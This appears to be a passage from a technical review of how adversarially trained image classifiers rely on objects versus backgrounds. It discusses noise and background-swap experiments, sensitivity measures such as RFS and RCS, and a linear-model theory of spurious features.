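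Whether a frequency counts as low depends on the size of the picture. A wave with 16 cycles across the frame is the finest that a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 picture can hold, but it falls in the lowest seventh of the frequency range for a 224-pixel ImageNet picture. Picture size can't explain the whole difference between the datasets, because Maiya and colleagues found much the same pattern after shrinking the ImageNet pictures.

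In general, adversarial training seems to favour robust features of any frequency, provided the architecture can learn them easily. Many of these features lie at low frequencies in ordinary photographs, but they may lie at other frequencies in medical or satellite images, where standard networks already depend on different cues.

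## Noise and swaps applied to objects and backgrounds

A low-frequency wave can cross both a cow and the field behind it, so the frequency tests don't show which part of a picture a classifier relies on. Testing this requires masks that mark which pixels belong to the object. Experimenters can then corrupt only the object or only the background, or paste the object onto a different background. Researchers call features of the object core features, and features that merely tend to occur with it, such as water behind a ship, spurious features.

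### Noise on one region at a time

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds*, hired online workers to outline the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet pictures. The resulting dataset, RIVAL10, has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. For each pretrained network, they kept the internal features fixed and trained only a new final layer, or linear head, to sort images into the ten classes. They then added Gaussian noise to either the object or the background at seven strengths, with standard deviations from 30 to 210 on a 0 to 255 brightness scale.

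A network that tolerates noise well loses little accuracy in either case, which leaves little room for a gap between the two. Their measure, relative foreground sensitivity (RFS), corrects for this. If a_bg is the accuracy with a noisy background, a_fg the accuracy with a noisy object and ā the average of the two, then

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average. Suppose a network scores 80% with noisy backgrounds and 60% with noisy objects. The average is 70%, the largest possible gap is 60 points (100% and 40%), and RFS is 20/60, or 0.33. A network that scores 50% and 30% has the same 20-point gap, but its largest possible gap is 80 points, so its RFS is 0.25. A negative value would mean noise on the background reduces accuracy more than noise on the object.

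Robust ResNets had the lowest average RFS of any group tested, well below standard ResNets. This group was a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, each trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. Two more networks trained with a budget of 1 had similar values. Low accuracy on the ten classes is unlikely to explain the low RFS, because the ResNet-50 with a budget of 1 scored 97.3% on clean images, higher than the standard ResNet-18 (95.5%).

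At a given strength, noise changes a large region more in total than a small one. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues therefore repeated the test with noise of equal ℓ2 length in both regions and found nearly the same trends. All of this noise is far larger than the perturbations used to train the robust networks. Even the weakest noise, spread over half of a 224×224-pixel image, has an ℓ2 length of about 32. A general weakness to strong noise should still mostly cancel out, because the test compares two regions under the same noise.

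As in the masking tests, a large fall in accuracy may mean only that the network is oversensitive to the noise. Replacing the background with plain grey avoids this problem. With this change, robust ResNets were again among the networks that lost the most accuracy, along with networks trained by SimCLR, a contrastive method. This seems to conflict with the robust ResNet-50's good results on black silhouettes against white. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that a grey background lowers the contrast at the object's edge, and robust networks do badly at low contrast.

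Moayeri, Pope and colleagues made heat maps with Grad-CAM, which uses a network's activations and gradients to highlight influential regions. The maps did not reveal the large differences in RFS between some groups of networks, because they overlapped with the objects about equally well for all the groups.

### Core regions in all 1,000 classes

A new linear head may weigh features differently from the classifier it replaces. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, tested networks with their original 1,000-class heads. Outlining objects by hand in every class was too much work, so they took the five neurons in a robust network that best predicted each class. Online workers looked at pictures that strongly activated each neuron and judged whether it responded to the object (core) or to something else. The workers labelled 4,370 of the 5,000 class-neuron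 pairs as core. Each picture's core mask was the area where its core neurons were active, slightly enlarged.

Singla and colleagues added noise inside or outside this mask and applied the RFS formula, calling the result relative core sensitivity (RCS). RCS averaged 0.44 for standard ResNets and 0.38 for robust ones, a small difference compared with the one between vision transformers (0.23) and convolutional networks (0.41). In a separate experiment, four training runs of the same ResNet-50 gave an RCS of 0.624 with a spread of 0.035.

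The masks come from a robust network, so they should favour robust networks. They cover the parts of the object that such a network responds to and may leave out parts that only standard networks use. Noise outside the mask would then corrupt some of the object parts that the standard network uses and lower its RCS, so the true difference could be larger than 0.06.

Another bias works in the opposite direction. The formula allows for accuracy of up to 100% with a noisy background, but noise rarely raises accuracy above its clean level. Consider a network with 56% clean accuracy that averages 40% across the noisy-object and noisy-background tests. It can score at most 56% with noisy backgrounds, so it must score at least 24% with noisy objects, which limits its RCS to 0.40. For a network with 76% clean accuracy and the same average, the limit is 0.90. Low clean accuracy can therefore reduce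 RCS by itself. This problem is mostly absent on RIVAL10, because every network there scored above 91% on clean pictures.

### Why an attack can make a spurious feature worth using

These results were surprising because many researchers had blamed spurious features for making networks easy to attack. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) used a linear model to show how adversarial training could increase a model's reliance on these features.

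Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature are almost always equal. A model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature, or 0.5 on each, and make nearly the same predictions. An attacker can shift the output by up to the attack budget times the dual norm of the weights. For an ℓ2 attack, the dual norm is the ℓ2 norm, and splitting the weight lowers it from 1 to √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71. For an ℓ∞ attack, the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm, which is 1 either way. Spreading weight over more features therefore makes the model more robust to ℓ2 attacks, because the attacker has to divide the budget among those features, but not to ℓ∞ attacks, because the attacker can change every feature by the full budget.

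This changes if the spurious feature has a larger scale. If its values are three times as large, a weight of 0.17 on it has the same effect as a weight of 0.5 did before. Splitting the weight then gives an ℓ1 norm of 0.5 + 0.17 = 0.67, so the split also helps against an ℓ∞ attack.

Spurious features sometimes disagree with core ones, and using them then costs accuracy. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi prove that, for normally distributed data, the expected squared error under attack is

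(1 − 2/π) · σ² + (√(2/π) · σ + ε‖θ‖\*)²

Here θ is the vector of weights, ‖θ‖\* its dual norm, and σ the standard deviation of the model's error on clean data. For example, give both features a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and let the target equal the core feature plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then σ is 0.10 for the core feature alone and 0.24 for the equal split. The expected errors are:

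| Attack during training | Core feature only | Equal split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 0.060 |
| ℓ2, budget 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.093 |
| ℓ2, budget 0.5 | 0.340 | 0.323 |
| ℓ∞, budget 0.5 | 0.340 | 0.505 |
| ℓ∞, budget 0.5, spurious feature three times as large | 0.340 | 0.301 |

The split is better only when the attack is strong enough to outweigh the lost accuracy. For ℓ∞ attacks, the spurious feature must also be larger.

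In simulations with two core and three spurious features, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi found the same pattern. As the ℓ1 or ℓ2 budget grew, more of the weight moved to the spurious features. Under ℓ∞ attacks, this happened only after they scaled those features up. When they then broke the correlation between core and spurious features, performance fell more for models trained on all the features than for models trained on the core ones alone.

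The theory treats core and spurious features as separate inputs. This is reasonable for an animal and the field behind it, but less so for a tint that covers the whole picture. The theory also describes the ideal solution for a linear model, and a deep network may not find that solution.

### Twenty robust networks on five datasets

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi then tested ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s adversarially trained on ImageNet. They tested each architecture at five ℓ2 budgets (0.25 to 5) and five ℓ∞ budgets (0.5/255 to 8/255), for a total of 20 robust networks, plus a standard baseline. Several of the shape and frequency studies also used these publicly released networks.

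On RIVAL10, relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) fell as the perturbation budget used in adversarial training grew, for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ networks. On Singla and colleagues' Salient ImageNet-1M, relative core sensitivity (RCS) fell with larger budgets for the ℓ2 networks but not for the ℓ∞ ones.

The next two tests swap backgrounds instead of adding noise. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet pictures sorted into nine broad classes such as dog, insect and vehicle. They cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from another picture. The new background comes from the same class in the Mixed-Same version and from a random class in Mixed-Rand. Both versions contain the same cutting and pasting marks, so the difference in accuracy between them, called the background gap, mainly reflects the loss of a matching background.

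Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks had a larger background gap than the standard baseline. A robust network has lower accuracy to begin with, so Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi also divided the gap by the accuracy on Mixed-Same. The ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its Mixed-Same accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

Waterbirds is a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The bird matches the background in 95% of the training pictures but only half of the test pictures. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi trained a new linear head on each network's fixed features and compared accuracy on matching and mismatched test pictures. All ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks had a larger accuracy gap than the baseline.

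ObjectNet contains photos that workers took of household objects in their own homes, often from odd angles and in unusual places. Robust networks lost a larger share of their ImageNet accuracy on these photos than standard networks. On the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, where the background still matches the object, all the networks lost about the same share.

Wide ResNet-50s gave broadly similar results, as did five other architectures trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, so the direction of the ℓ2 result is consistent across architectures. For ℓ∞ training, we would expect five networks out of ten on ImageNet-9 if the training had no effect, although the gaps tended to grow with the budget.

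### How much of this is lower accuracy?

Robust networks are less accurate, and Xiao and colleagues had already found that less accurate standard networks tend to depend more on backgrounds. Their figures show how large this effect can be. Dividing the gap by the accuracy on Mixed-Same gives these results for three networks without adversarial training:

| Standard network | ImageNet accuracy | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Relative drop |
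|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 67.9% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 19.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.2% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 14.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.6% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 7.3% |

The standard MobileNetV3 has a slightly larger relative drop than the robust ResNet-50 with a budget of 5, which scores only 56.1% on ImageNet. EfficientNet-B0 has twice the relative drop of the standard ResNet-50 at almost the same accuracy, so the relative drop can double from one standard network to another.

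The robust ResNet-50 and its baseline have the same architecture, so architecture can't explain the result, but the robust model's lower accuracy could. If a network gets a weaker signal from the object, the same background signal will decide the answer in more pictures. Such a network does rely more on background, but any training that weakened its object recognition might have the same effect. An undertrained standard ResNet-50 with about 56% accuracy, like the control that Zhang and Zhu used, would help separate the effect of adversarial training from that of lower accuracy, but Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi did not include one.

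Their correction for accuracy on ObjectNet is also incomplete. It assumes that networks using the same cues would keep the same fraction of their ImageNet accuracy on ObjectNet. Suppose instead that every network's accuracy were 40 points lower on ObjectNet. A network at 76% on ImageNet would drop to 36%, keeping 47% of its accuracy, and one at 56% would drop to 16%, keeping 29%. The second network would keep a smaller fraction even if both used the same cues. ImageNet-C is a useful comparison, but it doesn't show that accuracy on ObjectNet should follow the same rule.

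The ObjectNet result is the weakest of the five as evidence about backgrounds, because ObjectNet also changes viewpoint and rotation. Gavrikov and colleagues found that robust networks do worse than standard ones on rotated pictures, which could account for some of the drop. A network that depends on the arrangement of an object's parts may also misclassify a chair lying on its side, whatever the background.

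### New heads and the ℓ∞ exception

RIVAL10 and Waterbirds both require a new linear head, so they test the features and the head together. The Waterbirds head is trained on pictures whose background matches the bird's class 95% of the time. If a robust network's features describe birds less precisely, the head will give more weight to the background, even if the original ImageNet classifier did not. Training the heads on an equal mix of matching and mismatched pictures would show whether the robust features contain enough information to classify the bird.

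ImageNet-9 and Salient ImageNet-1M keep the original heads. The ℓ2 result holds on both, so new heads can't be the whole explanation for it.

With ℓ∞ training, however, RFS falls on RIVAL10 while RCS does not fall on Salient ImageNet-1M. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi suggest that feature scale explains the difference. With ten very different classes, an attacker must change a background a lot to make it suggest the wrong class, whereas a smaller change may be enough with 1,000 classes. Their theory predicts that ℓ∞ training increases the use of spurious features only when those features are large. However, they didn't measure the scale of any background feature, and the two tests differ in their heads and in how the masks were made. Repeating the Salient ImageNet-1M test with new ten-class heads would show whether the heads matter.

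Some ℓ∞-trained Wide ResNets had a smaller background gap than the standard network. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi point out that their theory explains why ℓ∞ training might ignore a spurious feature, but not why it would reduce a network's existing use of one.

### A colour cue the attacker can't reverse

In another experiment, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi added a spurious feature to CIFAR-10 to test whether it made networks easier to attack. They tinted most pictures from five classes red and most from the other five green, then gave ResNet-18s standard training. In the strongest version, 95% of the pictures had the tint that matched their class. The test pictures were tinted in the same proportions.

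Networks trained with a stronger link between tint and class were more accurate on clean pictures, as expected. Their advantage was up to four times as large under attack. Making the pictures brighter or darker instead of tinting them gave a similar result.

The size of the tint probably explains this. It raises every value in one colour channel by 0.25, or about 64 brightness steps, and has an ℓ2 length of 8. The common CIFAR-10 attack limits, 8/255 per value or 0.5 in ℓ2 length, are too small to weaken it much. The tint is a robust feature unrelated to the object, whereas the faint patterns in the relabelling experiments were non-robust features. Both kinds can be spurious, but only non-robust features make a network easy to attack. Whether spurious features cause vulnerability, and whether robustness removes them, therefore depends on which kind they are.

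The experiment shows why adversarial training might make networks use the tint more, since the tint gives them some evidence about the class that remains after the attack. It doesn't show that such training would have this effect, because the networks tested had no adversarial training.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi fine-tuned networks on pictures with real backgrounds, from either Mixed-Same or Mixed-Rand, and attacked them on test pictures of the same type. Backgrounds that matched the object's class raised accuracy on clean pictures, and in nearly all cases they raised accuracy under attack by more.

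### When ℓ∞ attacks reduce the use of spurious features

In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) offer a possible explanation for the smaller gaps. They analysed a linear classifier with one core feature, which always matches the label, and one spurious feature, which matches it with some probability. To simplify the mathematics, they replaced adversarial training with two stages. They first fit a classifier to clean data, then used it to perturb the data and fit a second classifier to the perturbed data. They tested the second classifier on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

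Small ℓ∞ perturbations improved accuracy on this test when the spurious correlation was moderate. When the correlation was strong, they also helped if the core feature separated the classes better than the spurious one, but both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations could reduce accuracy if the spurious feature separated them better.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the features have equal variance and the clean classifier puts a weight of 2 on the core feature and 1 on the spurious one. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.1 shifts both features by the same amount, which lowers the weights to about 1.9 and 0.9. The spurious feature loses 10% of its weight and the core feature only 5%. If the spurious feature had the larger weight, the core feature would lose the larger share. An ℓ2 attack shifts each feature in proportion to its weight, so both lose about the same share. (The full solution also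 readjusts how much the classifier trusts the spurious feature, which the calculation leaves out.)

Wang and colleagues confirmed the pattern on artificial two-dimensional data, with the two stages and with ordinary adversarial training. They did not test images, and note that it is hard to measure how well a feature separates the classes in real images. Their theory can explain mixed ℓ∞ results, but it can't yet predict which image networks will depend more on background.

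The claim that adversarial training increases the use of background therefore needs to be narrower than it was in 2022. The evidence that ℓ2 training has this effect is fairly good, though it comes mostly from one family of released networks, and no study has properly controlled for accuracy. For ℓ∞ training, both the experiments and the newer theory suggest that training can increase or decrease the use of background.

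### Object size and training recipe

A network's background gap also depends on how large the objects are. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, cropped objects from ImageNet pictures, filled the holes with generated background, and pasted the crops back at three sizes, in the centre or in a corner. They used either the object's own background or a random one. None of the networks they tested was adversarially trained. For objects in the centre of a 224-pixel picture, two ResNet-50s scored as follows:

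| Network | Width of object | Own background | Random background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic recipe | 56 pixels | 38.6% | 8.7% | 29.9 points |
| Basic recipe | 112 pixels | 65.9% | 46.6% | 19.3 points |
| Heavy augmentation | 56 pixels | 49.1% | 13.2% | 36.0 points |
| Heavy augmentation | 112 pixels | 72.9% | 45.1% | 27.8 points |

The background mattered more when objects were small, and an object's size had a much stronger effect than its position. A single background gap therefore averages over the object sizes in a dataset. If robust networks ignore fine detail, they may be at a particular disadvantage with small objects, and the difference between them and standard networks could grow as objects get smaller.

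The training recipe also matters, as in the shape tests. The network trained with heavy augmentation was more accurate on ordinary pictures than the one trained with the basic recipe (80.3% compared with 76.1%), but it had the larger gap at both sizes. With the 112-pixel object in the corner, its gap was 31.8 points, compared with 17.6 for the basic recipe.

A stricter version of the ImageNet-9 test would also help. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) pairs each Mixed-Same picture with a Mixed-Rand picture that contains the same object at the same size and position. Researchers could use such pairs to count how many answers change when only the background changes, and sort the results by object size. Nobody appears to have run this version on matched standard and robust networks.

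### More shape and more background

Adversarial training can make a network depend more on both shape and background. Shape bias compares an object's shape with a competing texture, while RFS and the background gap compare the object with its surroundings. A network that can no longer use much of the texture can therefore show both a higher shape bias and more reliance on the background.

Suppose a standard network's evidence for "cow" consists of 5 points from the texture of the hide, 3 from the shape and 2 from the grass. Adversarial training cuts the texture to 1 point and leaves the shape and grass unchanged. Shape's share of the evidence from the object rises from 3/8 to 3/4, and the background's share of all the evidence rises from 2/10 to 2/6. If we replace the grass with a background that counts 2 points against "cow", the total falls from 10 to 6 for the standard network and from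 6 to 2 for the robust one. The robust network is much closer to a wrong answer, although it gives shape and background the same weight as before.

Two earlier results fit this account. Most robust ResNet-50s recognised line drawings no better than the standard one, and the robust AlexNet had fewer dog and cat detectors but more sky detectors. The account is probably incomplete, because the robust ResNet-50 recognised more silhouettes, which have neither texture nor background.

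Backgrounds also contain shapes, such as a horizon or a row of trees, and shuffling a picture's tiles breaks them up along with the object. Part of the extra accuracy that robust networks lose on shuffled pictures may therefore be due to the disrupted layout of the scene. Researchers could test this with RIVAL10's masks by shuffling only the tiles inside the object, or only those outside it.
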